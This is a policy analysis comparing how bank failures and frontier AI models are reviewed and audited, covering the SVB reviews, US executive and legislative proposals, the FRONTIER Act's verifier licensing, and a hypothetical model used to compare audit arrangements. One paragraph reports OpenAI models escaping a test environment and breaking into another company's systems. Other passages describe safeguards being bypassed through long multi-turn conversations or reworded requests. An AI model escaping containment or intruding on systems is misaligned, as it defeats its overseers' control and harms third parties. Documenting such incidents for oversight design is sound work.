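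The Fed's inspector general, who audits the Board but does not supervise banks, reported in September 2023 on the failure of Silicon Valley Bank. US law requires such a review when a bank failure costs the deposit insurance fund a large sum, and this one cost about $16 billion. The Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) attributes the failure to the bank's rapid growth, concentrated and uninsured deposits, weak controls and long-term securities. The inspector general also found that the supervisors' approach had not evolved with the bank (PYMNTS's *SVB’s Collapse Cost $16 Billion, and Fed’s Watchdog Wants to Know Why*) and that examiners should have looked closely at the danger rising interest rates posed to its investments (Banking Exchange's *Federal Reserve Should Have Scrutinized SVB’s Interest Rate Risk*).

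GAO, the auditor that had examined the FDA for Congress, also reviewed the 2023 bank failures. According to GARP (2023), an association of risk managers, GAO conceded that it probably did not yet have the complete picture and planned to look further at how supervisors made their decisions. American Banker reported that all three government reviews found the same basic weaknesses in the bank.

In June 2023 Michelle Bowman, a member of the Fed's Board, objected that Barr's review was the work of one Board member and that the others had not reviewed it before publication, according to Central Banking's *Fed’s Bowman questions Barr’s bank failures report*. After she became vice chair for supervision, the Fed hired an outside firm, Starling, to conduct a new review. The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* now describes the 2023 review as internal, hurried and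 limited in scope.

Bowman announced Starling's first findings in September 2026. Starling found that supervisors knew or should have known of SVB's main weaknesses by March 2022, a year before it failed, but did not act promptly and decisively. It attributed this partly to a long-standing culture of risk aversion, in which some staff thought it safer to do nothing unless they were certain they were right, and partly to confusion over who could decide. NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026) reports that Starling found neither the 2018 changes nor any directive from Quarles had caused the delays.

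A second interim review found that supervisors had taken substantial action but had not fixed the problems. Starling blamed the division of responsibility between the Board and the regional Reserve Banks. The four people who had served as vice chair for supervision or done the job disagreed about that division. Three described the position's authority as executive and one as federated, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure* (2026). The two sets of findings are compatible if the supervisors wrote many criticisms but did not force the bank to respond, as the 31 open findings suggest.

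| Review | Who selected the reviewers | Time after the failure | Why supervision fell short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fed's internal review | The Fed's vice chair, Barr | Seven weeks | Looser rules and less assertive supervision |
| Inspector general | The law assigns the task | Six months | Supervision did not keep up with the bank's growth |
| Starling, first findings | The Fed under Bowman | Three and a half years | Risk aversion and unclear authority |

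### Where the inside and outside reviews disagree

The reviewers largely agree that the Fed saw serious problems and responded too weakly. They disagree about whether the looser rules and the change of approach under Quarles were to blame.

Barr's review and Starling's agree more about staff behaviour than the political argument implies. According to a letter to Bowman published by the Senate Banking Committee, Barr's review found that staff had felt a need to gather more evidence than in the past before issuing findings, which caused delays. Starling found staff who would not act until they were certain. Barr's review treats this caution as a recent change, whereas Starling treats it as an old habit. *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, a commentary on the 2023 review by the blog bankregblog, notes that earlier post-mortems had found risk aversion and deference among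 Fed supervisors, which favours Starling's view. The habit could still have worsened, which the Fed could check by comparing how long examiners took to turn a concern into a formal finding at similar banks before and after 2018.

The inspector general's view counts for more here than either of theirs, because that office neither wrote the looser rules nor supervised SVB. According to the same letter, the inspector general found that the Fed's 2019 rule, which adjusted requirements to a bank's size and risk, was one of the key reasons supervision did not keep pace with SVB. This supports Barr's conclusion. Starling counters, among other things, that Quarles left the post in October 2021, before the weaknesses were most apparent. But supervisors may keep following a policy after the official who introduced it has left.

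Bowman had a stake in the review she commissioned because she had voted for the 2019 rule. The review found that the 2018 changes had not caused the delays. Reuters (2026) reported that in March 2026, just after the Fed hired Starling, she told an interviewer that SVB's collapse was a failure of supervision and of bank management. Quarles had done work for Starling. Dennis Kelleher, head of the reform group Better Markets, predicted that the review would support Bowman's view that supervisors should focus on financial risks instead of procedures.

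None of this makes the findings wrong. Comati, writing for a finance centre at MIT, argues independently that SVB's risks were visible for its whole 15 years as a regional bank, and that supervisors focused on process and reacted only after losses appeared. Bowman holds a similar view, but she did not commission Comati's work. Starling also spoke to several of SVB's independent directors, whose account was missing from the existing record, according to Starling's founder, Stephen Scott.

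But an outside firm is not independent of the official who hires it. Starling's review was also limited because several former Fed employees refused to be interviewed and memories had faded after more than three years. When Bowman announced the first findings, the Fed did not release the full report, so outsiders could not check how Starling had ruled out the 2018 changes. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, accused the review of rewriting history. She later asked who had let some outside experts see a report early, according to Law360's *Warren Presses Fed For Details Of Early SVB Report Access*.

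The risk aversion Starling describes also differs from the reluctance described by critics of dual-role bodies, because it comes from fear that a new criticism might prove mistaken rather than from a wish to protect an old approval. Bringing in someone who had no part in the earlier decisions would not help much if that person were just as afraid of being wrong. In response, the Fed introduced monthly reports through which examiners can raise unresolved concerns directly with senior supervisors. These reports should help with unclear authority, but they will do less for examiners who are too cautious to raise a concern at all.

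### Britain's duty to investigate regulatory failure

Both the Barr and Starling reviews began because senior Fed officials wanted them. In Britain, by contrast, the Financial Services Act 2012 requires the FCA to investigate and report to the Treasury if it appears to the FCA that a serious regulatory failure may have contributed to significant harm to consumers or markets. The Prudential Regulation Authority has a similar duty, and the Treasury can also order an investigation.

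An obvious weakness of the FCA's duty to investigate its own failures is that the FCA decides whether it appears to have failed. If it sincerely saw nothing wrong, it would not have to investigate. The American rule for inspectors general avoids this problem by using the size of the loss to the deposit insurance fund as the trigger, so nobody has to admit a possible error before the review begins. However, a loss threshold will miss failures that did harm without costing the fund much. It could miss a case like London Capital & Finance, whose victims held bonds rather than insured bank deposits.

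The Treasury Committee's call for an investigation into LCF helped to start one, which the FCA requested and the Treasury agreed to. The FCA says it appointed Gloster with the Treasury's approval and that the Treasury published her report. The FCA therefore could not choose the reviewer alone or withhold an unwelcome report. Bowman's review of SVB had neither check when it began, and she had not committed to publishing even its main findings.

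Gloster also said which office-holders were responsible, while the Fed says its new review is not about assigning blame. Naming people can make them defensive. At the Treasury Committee's hearing, one of the former supervision directors accepted the findings only after Gloster had distinguished responsibility from culpability. A review that avoids blame may get franker interviews, although several former Fed employees declined to speak to Starling.

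## What AI laws, bills and orders say about who reviews and who checks later

As of early December 2026, no US federal law requires a company to get approval before releasing an AI model. The government examines some frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones) before release, but only if their developers agree. Congress is considering bills that would make this review mandatory. China requires companies to register many public AI services, and the European Union mostly supervises general-purpose models after release.

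### What already operates in the United States

On 2 June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order asking AI companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, 2026). The order expressly rules out compulsory licensing or preclearance, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The order told a group led by the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States, to design the process. The White House says it will keep the resulting framework secret, which De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) criticises. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), summarising reporting by Axios, says the framework exempts open-source models.

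A developer can legally decline the review, but the government has other ways to apply pressure. In June it used an export-control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days, according to De Mooy. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, says two models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days. De Mooy suspects that companies cooperate because they expect resisting to be worse for them.

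A developer that gives the NSA's group 30 days and hears no objection will probably treat that as clearance, regardless of what the order calls it. If the model later causes serious harm, the reviewers will have to consider whether they missed something. They publish neither their criteria nor their conclusions, so outsiders could not tell whether they had cleared the model or only looked at it. This secrecy protects the reviewers from embarrassment and leaves later inspectors very little to examine.

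The Commerce Department's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was reviewing models by May 2026 under voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to CNA's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts*. Its first agreements, in 2024, gave it access to models both before and after release, so it may have to retest a model it has already examined. CAISI cannot stop a release, and it depends on developers for access, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them.

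CAISI's position is also insecure, because Congress has never formally authorised it and the Commerce Secretary changed its name and focus in 2025. A June 2026 House draft bill would have put it into law with $100 million a year for three years, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

The main federal arrangement for checks after release is a voluntary accord that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed with Trump in September. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that the accord relies largely on internal and external auditors. On 3 December the White House announced that each company would hire an external auditor by the end of the year. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports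 that the companies will also aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by 31 January 2027. The auditors will not review their own approvals, at least at first, but each developer chooses its own auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did before Duflo and colleagues changed the system.

California and New York go further than the federal government. Their laws already require developers to publish a safety framework and their test results, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

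### Europe, China and Britain

The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats general-purpose models differently from high-risk uses of AI. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the models. Developers don't need the office's approval to release a model, so if the office later investigates one, it isn't judging its own earlier decision to approve it. The office can demand documents, and it can test a model or appoint independent experts to test it. The Commission can tell a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine it for refusing.

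Under the EU AI Act, a private certifier known as a notified body must examine the developer's work before some high-risk systems are sold, including AI in certain medical devices. Developers of most other high-risk systems assess their own work. The Act's rules for high-risk systems start to apply later than its rules for general-purpose models.

A notified body has a dual role. It certifies a developer's quality controls, later audits them, and can suspend or withdraw the certificate. The developer chooses and pays the notified body. The Act tries to protect the body's judgement through conflict-of-interest rules and supervision by national authorities. Certificates expire after four or five years, depending on the type of system, and renewal requires another review, which the same body can carry out.

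China's 2023 rules on generative AI require providers of services that could influence public opinion to carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, in practice before launch. The same administration later inspects services alongside other ministries and can have them suspended. Of the bodies described here, it most resembles a banking supervisor that both licenses banks and examines them. But its reviews cover political content as well as safety, so its record would be a poor guide to how well a body with both roles catches dangerous capabilities.

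Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models but is not a regulator and cannot approve or block them. It may still be reluctant to admit that it missed a danger in an earlier test, but it never had to decide whether the model should go on sale.

| Scheme | Who reviews before release | Who can stop a model | Who checks later | What protects independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order of June 2026 | NSA-led group, if the developer agrees | Nobody under the order itself | Nobody has to | Hard to judge, because the criteria are secret |
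| CAISI agreements | CAISI, if the developer agrees | Not CAISI | CAISI, if the developer agrees | Government staff, but developers control access |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | The developer | European Commission | AI Office | No clearance to defend; outside experts |
| EU rules for high-risk systems | A notified body for some, the developer for most | Notified bodies, through certificates; national authorities | Notified bodies and national authorities | Conflict-of-interest rules and official supervision |
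| China's registration system | Cyberspace Administration | Cyberspace Administration | Cyberspace Administration and other ministries | The 2023 rules do not separate the roles |
| UK AI Security Institute | The institute, if the developer agrees | Not the institute | The institute, through research | It approves nothing |

### Bills and company proposals

The American AI Security Act would give the NSA a direct approval role. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it in the House on 10 November 2026. Developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for capabilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days for the review, with a possible 30-day extension, and the developer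 would generally have to follow its recommendations before release.

The NSA would review the model again before the developer deployed a substantially modified version. If it then found a danger it had missed the first time, it could avoid criticising its own earlier review by attributing the danger to the modifications. An outsider could check that explanation only by running the same test on both versions, so the NSA would need to keep the original model or be able to get it from the developer.

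According to MeriTalk, the bill would also let a developer release a model if the government missed its deadline. This would stop the NSA from delaying a release indefinitely. But it would also let a reviewer who was unsure about a model avoid responsibility by letting the deadline pass, since nobody would have approved the release. The NSA might find it easier to criticise the model later, but the public would have lost the protection of the first review.

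Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviewers. The NSA has both, and no developer pays it. But the agency also gathers intelligence, so it may value some of the hacking abilities it would be reviewing as dangers.

Under Anthropic's framework of June 2026, developers would test their own models and engage at least one qualified independent evaluator to publish a review of those tests and of their risk reports. The government would set standards for evaluators and could block or deter a dangerous deployment. An evaluator could therefore criticise a model without having authorised its release. However, it might still have to revisit its own earlier review, and the developer would choose the evaluator.

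A draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress leaked in October. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reported that evaluators would need no licence, and that the government could block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent. The judge would not have approved the model earlier, so they would have no decision of their own to defend. But without licences, regulators could not stop a careless evaluator by revoking one. Anthropic promised to rewrite the bill's wording on state laws.

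In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed stronger measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), including outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies and government power to block risky training. These evaluators would see problems that never reach a written report. They would also share offices and routines with the people they assess, and the experiments by Gunia and colleagues suggest this could make them more forgiving of those people's decisions.

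Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* describes a bill under negotiation that would legally require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophes and let the government block unsafe models, subject to a challenge in federal court. The Commerce Secretary could demand proof of reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test products, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). If the Secretary could also block releases, one department, Commerce, would test models, decide whether to block them and check them later.

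The negotiators had published no text by mid-September and disagreed about who should run the safety tests, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The talks had stalled by the end of that month, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Trump had also suggested that he would not sign a bill setting new rules for AI.

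| Proposal | Who reviews before release | Who can stop a model | Who checks later | What protects independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | NSA | NSA, unless it misses its deadline | NSA, after substantial changes | No developer pays the reviewer |
| Anthropic's June framework | The developer and an independent evaluator | Government | Independent evaluator | Official standards for evaluators |
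| Senate draft | Under dispute | Government | Government auditors | Court challenges |
| FRONTIER Act | The developer | Commerce Secretary, in an emergency | Licensed private verifier | Licensing, conflict-of-interest rules, published reports |

### How the FRONTIER Act would work

The most detailed plan for checking models after release is the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Its main authors are Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer would have to publish a report on such a model by the time of its release, but would not need permission to release it.

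The bill places its strictest duties on companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. Each must hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body that the government licenses to assess how well the company controls catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a listed danger, such as help with a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control.

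The IVO judges whether the developer's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. It can ask for unredacted records and access to staff and systems, and it also looks at models that the company uses only internally. A normal assessment runs as follows:

- At least every six months, the IVO sends a report to the developer and to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security at the same time.
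- Within 14 days, the developer tells the IVO how it will carry out any corrections the IVO recommended.
- Within another seven days, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether that response is adequate.
- Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the developer sends the Under Secretary its response, including the IVO's opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the report.

Because the finished report goes to both at once, a developer cannot delay or soften it, but the developer might still influence a draft. IPCO removed a correct finding from its draft report on Agent X after MI5 denied it. The bill does not prevent an IVO from showing its draft to a developer, as IPCO did with MI5.

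The IVO must also report outside this cycle. If it determines that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, it must tell the Under Secretary and the developer within seven days. The same deadline applies if its recommended corrections would no longer be adequate, or if something the developer told the government is no longer accurate. If a model's failings pose an imminent catastrophic risk, the IVO must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

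The seven-day deadline starts only when the IVO reaches a determination. An IVO therefore has no deadline if it never resolves its doubts or sincerely judges the new evidence to be harmless. The Financial Conduct Authority's duty to investigate its own failures has the same weakness.

An IVO does not approve releases, but it faces much the same self-review problem as a regulator that does. Its senior official signs a finding that the developer's precautions are adequate, and the public can read a version of that finding. Six months later, the same IVO assesses the same developer again. If it has recommended a correction in the meantime and accepted the developer's plan for making it, the IVO must also judge its own advice in the new report.

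The bill creates a separate compliance audit for companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. The auditor checks whether a developer followed its own safety framework, whereas an IVO judges whether the framework is good enough. The largest companies need both. The developer may not make the compliance auditor's pay depend on the results, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The section on IVOs does not repeat these bans, but the Under Secretary could add them, because the bill requires conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs and leaves the details to regulation.

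### When an IVO gains by speaking up

The bill would oblige the Under Secretary to revoke an IVO's licence on certain findings, including that models the IVO verified "fail to achieve or have failed to achieve" acceptable protection against catastrophic risk. To keep its licence in that case, the IVO must show that it had identified the fault in a report and recommended an adequate correction. It must also show that the model fell short because the developer did not make the correction, not because of any weakness in the IVO's own work.

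Fathom (2026), the non-profit organisation that developed this model of verification, praises the bill for letting the government revoke an IVO's licence when its work "does not hold up in the field". The rule gives an IVO a good reason to warn the developer about a newly discovered fault. If it does so and proposes a sound remedy, it cannot lose its licence because the developer ignores the advice. If it keeps quiet, it risks losing its licence when someone else notices the fault.

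The incentive changes when the IVO discovers a fault it missed in an earlier report. Suppose that in January it finds a company's safeguards against biological weapons adequate, but in May it realises that simply rewording a request would have bypassed them. It reports this within seven days, and the company fixes the problem in a week. Read literally, the rule would still take away the IVO's licence, because the model "failed to achieve" acceptable protection from January to May and the IVO cannot blame the developer for ignoring a recommendation it had not yet made.

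| What the IVO does | Effect on its licence, read literally |
|---|---|
| Reports a fault at the first opportunity with an adequate remedy, which the developer ignores | Keeps it |
| Reports a fault at the first opportunity, but its remedy proves too weak | Loses it |
| Reports a fault that it missed earlier, which the developer then fixes | Loses it |
| Hides a fault that it missed earlier, and nobody finds out | Keeps it |
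| Hides a fault that it missed earlier, and somebody finds out | Loses it |
| Reports that a new capability has overtaken a sound finding, and the developer responds promptly | Unclear |

The last case is unclear because the bill does not define "verified" or say how long a model must fall short before it counts as a failure. The Under Secretary could settle this through regulations, for example by giving developers a short period to respond before a newly discovered gap counts against the IVO. Regulations could less easily excuse an IVO's own mistakes, because the bill expressly withholds the defence where the IVO's assessment was deficient.

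An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the Under Secretary's reading. Suppose a licence is worth $100 million in future profit, and there is a 30% chance that someone else will discover a fault the IVO missed. Staying silent then has an expected cost of $30 million. If reporting the mistake always leads to revocation, reporting it costs $100 million. If the Under Secretary revokes the licence in only one case in ten, reporting has an expected cost of $10 million and becomes the better choice.

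The developer can reverse this result by taking its business elsewhere. The bill does not stop a developer from changing IVOs or require it to explain why. If the IVO expects to lose $25 million when an annoyed client leaves, the expected cost of confessing rises to $32.5 million, even under the forgiving Under Secretary, which is slightly more than the expected cost of staying silent. A higher chance of discovery would favour confessing here, but not under the literal reading, because an IVO that is certain to lose its licence by confessing gains nothing from it, however likely exposure is.

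An IVO that hides a mistake faces few other penalties under the bill. Knowingly making a material omission in a report is prohibited and is another ground for revocation, but the civil fines in the section on verification apply to developers. The bill also protects licensed IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed, unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Other laws against deceiving the government might apply, though prosecutors would have to prove what the IVO knew.

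The rule could also encourage too many warnings. An IVO is safest if its reports list every conceivable weakness and recommend the strictest remedy for each, because it can later show that it gave the relevant warning. If a report contains 80 warnings, both the developer and the Under Secretary may struggle to tell which three are urgent. Clients' reluctance to pay for such reports pushes IVOs the other way, but there is no reason to expect the two pressures to balance at the right level.

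### The official who licenses the verifiers

The Under Secretary would write the rules for IVOs, license them, oversee them and decide when one had failed. The bill would therefore shift much of the dual role of approving and later overseeing from models to their verifiers.

Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary has to find that every element of the applicant's plan is adequate to keep the models it assesses acceptably safe. If an IVO follows its plan faithfully and the models still fall short, the Under Secretary must have approved an inadequate plan, and revoking the licence on that ground would mean admitting it. The bill has separate grounds for revocation if the IVO misdescribed its plan or departed from it, or if new technology has made its methods obsolete. Concluding that one of these applied would be more comfortable, because the official could remove a bad verifier without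 conceding that the licence was a mistake.

An Under Secretary also has a practical reason to be lenient, because the first licences may go to only a few organisations and a developer whose IVO lost its licence would need another with enough trained staff. Like the regulator in Morrison and White's model of bank licensing, the Under Secretary might also tolerate a weak IVO for fear that revoking its licence would lead people to distrust all the others.

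The bill provides some outside checks. Expert panels could advise on granting and revoking licences, and the Government Accountability Office would report every year on the number of IVOs, their capacity and their independence from the AI industry. The office would not have to examine whether the Under Secretary was right to license a particular IVO, but Congress could ask it to. Such a review would be possible because developers and IVOs would have to keep unredacted reports and supporting material for at least five years.

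The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings. This could resemble the surprise re-checks in Gujarat if a different IVO did the work, which the bill allows but does not require.

State attorneys general could provide a more independent check because they would not be defending a federal licensing decision of their own. Those who opt in would receive the IVOs' reports and could sue developers for penalties. But the bill would stop states from imposing their own new requirements on transparency, auditing and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois as the targets of this restriction.

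### The power to stop a model

Under the bill, only the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary but could act without their agreement. The person making the decision would therefore not be the one who licensed the IVO. However, the Secretary appoints the Under Secretary, and both would be embarrassed if a licensed IVO had vouched for a dangerous model.

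A provisional order lasts at most 45 days, and a final order lapses after 90 days unless the Secretary makes a new finding based on current facts. The developer can ask for a hearing, where the Secretary must show adequate evidence. The developer can also challenge a final order in the federal court in Washington. The Secretary must send every order to Congress and publish the final ones, with redactions where necessary.

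These safeguards protect developers from overly harsh orders, but the bill does much less to protect the public from a Secretary who does too little. If an IVO refers an imminent risk and the Secretary decides not to act, the Secretary does not have to give written reasons or notify Congress. The twice-yearly reports to Congress must list the orders issued but need not mention the referrals turned down. Forbearance would therefore be hard for outsiders to see, much as it is in banking.

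Fathom wants the government to be able to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. This would help in the many cases where the evidence is worrying but falls short of an emergency. It would also give officials more decisions to defend later.

The bill requires IVOs to be independent of the AI industry but sets no matching rule for the Secretary or Under Secretary, who would be subject to general federal ethics law. The lack of a matching rule could matter in practice. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with the family of the current Secretary, Howard Lutnick, influenced his decisions about an Nvidia customer suspected of smuggling chips.

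### Rotation and the bill's prospects

The FRONTIER Act has no rotation rule, so a developer could keep the same IVO indefinitely, and the same senior official could sign every report. The bill also doesn't limit how long the annual compliance auditors can serve. The Under Secretary has broad power to make other rules for IVOs and could use it to require a change of firm or lead assessor, but the bill doesn't oblige the Under Secretary to consider doing so.

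Verification would also take time to begin. The Under Secretary would have 180 days after enactment to write the licensing rules. The largest developers would have up to a year from the first suitable licence to hire an IVO. If the bill were enacted in March 2027 and the Under Secretary issued the rules on the last day allowed, some developers might not have an IVO until September 2028 or later.

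Obernolte and Trahan introduced the bill with four co-sponsors on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to its energy and commerce committee and its science committee (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI package could be ready for a floor vote in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

Politico has since reported, according to Lau and colleagues, that Trahan was reworking the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, her coauthor, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would override only state laws that are less strict. It would also expand incident reporting and add audits for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement.

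Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses with the old Congress, so the FRONTIER Act and the American AI Security Act would have to start again. On 4 December AP reported that lawmakers still had no clear consensus on the core of a federal law. That gives the FRONTIER Act's drafters time to decide how the licence rule should treat an IVO that reports its own mistake.

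## Which safeguards suit the review and later audit of AI models

Suppose a law requires a government review of powerful AI models before release and an audit if something later goes wrong. Lawmakers could give both jobs to one team, to separate teams in one body that share their files, or to two bodies. An example with an invented model, called Heron, and invented numbers shows what each choice would change.

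### One model under three arrangements

In March, Heron's developer gives the reviewers the model, its own test results and a description of its safeguards. The reviewers have 30 days. They worry most that Heron could help criminals break into hospital computers, so they send it 500 harmful requests, all short. The safeguards block 495. One reviewer, Mara, suspects that a patient user could get more help by spreading a request over a long conversation, but the team runs out of time to test this. The developer says its monitoring would catch such a user, and the reviewers clear Heron on day 30.

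In May, the developer updates Heron so that it remembers past conversations. It files a notice describing the change as minor, and nobody reopens the clearance. In July, a criminal uses a series of long conversations to get Heron's help with an attack on a hospital, which has to turn patients away for two days.

An audit should try the criminal's method on both versions. The method would work in 15 of 100 attempts on the March version and 60 of 100 on the updated one. The reviewers therefore missed a fault in March, and the update made it much worse.

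If one team does both the review and the later audit, Mara's suspicion is useful in May. She can see why memory matters, and she has little to lose by asking for a new test because nothing has gone wrong yet. By July, her suspicion is embarrassing. Her team could test only the updated version, report 60 successes in 100 and blame the update without anyone lying. The team could start the audit the next day if it were free, but it may be reviewing another developer's model against a deadline, while the audit has none. Drug reviewers at the FDA had the same reason to put new applications first.

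If the review and audit teams are separate but belong to one body, the audit team receives the May notice. The team will see the danger only if Mara wrote down her suspicion and someone on the team looks it up, even though the change is labelled minor. After the attack, the auditors need about a week to study the file. They didn't make the March decision and so don't have to defend it, but their director signed the clearance and will also sign the audit report.

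If one body clears a model and another audits it, nobody at the second body has to defend the clearance. But in May its staff see only a small change to a model that the first body has cleared. In July they have the incident report and the public clearance, but they must get the file from the first body and both versions of Heron from the developer. Negotiating access might take four weeks, or a few days if the law had given them a right to the file and both versions before release.

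| | One team | Two teams in one body | Two bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows in May that nobody tested long conversations | The team that gets the notice | The audit team, if it has read the file | Only the first body, unless it sent the file |
| Wait before the audit starts | A day, if the team is free | About a week | About four weeks, or a few days with access agreed in advance |
| Who would have to admit the March mistake | The auditors | The auditors' director | The other body |
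| Who would have to admit ignoring the May notice | The auditors | The auditors | The auditors |

The combined team does best in May and worst in July. The bottom row is the same for all three because any overseer makes its own decisions between the approval and the accident. With two bodies, the auditors would not have to judge their own clearance, but they would still have to judge their own supervision. The Federal Reserve had to do this with Silicon Valley Bank, even though it had not chartered the bank.

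How well outsiders can investigate an AI model depends heavily on their access. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an internal test environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI let two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the models' behaviour at its offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the investigators planned to spend two days there and needed six. They could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

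### How well supported each safeguard is

None of the main evidence for these safeguards comes from AI reviewers, so the ratings below describe how well each has worked elsewhere.

| Safeguard | Main support | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Payment not controlled by the developer | Field experiment on factory auditors | Strong, as part of a package |
| Random re-testing by a second evaluator | The same experiment | Strong, as part of a package |
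| Separate staff | Laboratory experiments and FDA cases | Moderate |
| Rotation | Loan officers' reports at one bank | Moderate, with evidence of costs |
| Shared files | The London Capital & Finance inquiry | Moderate |
| Outside review after a failure | Inquiries into banks and medicines | Moderate |
| Written reasons at approval | Court rulings and research on handovers | Limited |
| Fixed triggers for reopening a clearance | One laboratory experiment | Weak |

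*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed plan for payment. Developers would have to pay into a common fund. A separately governed administrator would choose the evaluators and pay them for completed stages of work, whatever they concluded. A developer could object to an evaluator for a documented conflict of interest or a lack of expertise, but could not pick a friendlier one. Part of the fund would be reserved for repeat tests and incident investigations, which neither the developers nor the original evaluators could veto. After the hospital attack, this reserve could pay for a test of the March version of Heron even if the original reviewers thought it unnecessary.

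This resembles the package that worked in Gujarat, but nobody knows which parts of that package mattered most. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that insurers could pay for audits, because they lose money if they misjudge a risk. The paper found little evidence on how well such alternatives work, and recommends research instead of choosing one.

Cost should not be the main obstacle. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that a basic audit lasting a few weeks or months would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and a deeper one $1 million or more. Two $1 million audits a year would be a tiny expense for the developers that face the FRONTIER Act's strictest duties.

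A second evaluator could re-test at random in two ways. It could repeat the whole review for a few randomly chosen models. If developers release 30 models a year, the reviewers wrongly clear three, and the second evaluator re-examines six, it has about an even chance of picking at least one of the three. Or it could repeat a random 20 of every 100 tests on each model. If the first reviewers had misreported five of the 100 results, it would have a 68% chance of repeating at least one of those five tests.

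Repeating tests discourages careless or dishonest reporting, but it wouldn't have exposed Heron's fault, because the reviewers never tested long conversations. The second evaluator also needs time to design and run its own tests.

If different staff do the review and the audit, they need to share files, which should include working notes as well as the final report. But reviewers who expect auditors to read their notes may leave out their doubts. A plan written before testing starts would help. Kalkar and colleagues would require one, with reasons for any later change, and Brundage and colleagues recommend something similar. If Mara's team had planned to test long conversations but hadn't done so, an auditor could see the gap without relying on her notes.

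Writing down only the reasons that defend a clearance might make reviewers more attached to it. The replications of Staw's experiment did not rule this out. It would be safer for reviewers to record what they did not test and which results would change their minds. They can also correct a clearance more easily if they wrote "we found no serious help with hacking in short conversations" than if they called Heron safe, because they can revise the narrower claim without admitting that they were careless.

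A dispute is hard to settle without published reasons for the decision. The US government forced Anthropic to take its Fable 5 model offline in June 2026. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026), an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, reports that the company denied that the technique at issue was dangerous, and said that rival models could do the same and that the government had shown almost none of its evidence. An outside reviewer would need to see that evidence to decide who was right.

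Fixed triggers would have helped most in May. If adding memory had automatically reopened the clearance, nobody would have needed to remember Mara's suspicion. Charnock and colleagues suggest triggers such as a major increase in capability, access to new tools, a change in monitoring or a serious incident. But many of these are visible only to the developer, so the overseer relies on the developer to report them. Automated checks can detect some changes to a public model from its answers, but not changes to models that a company uses only internally.

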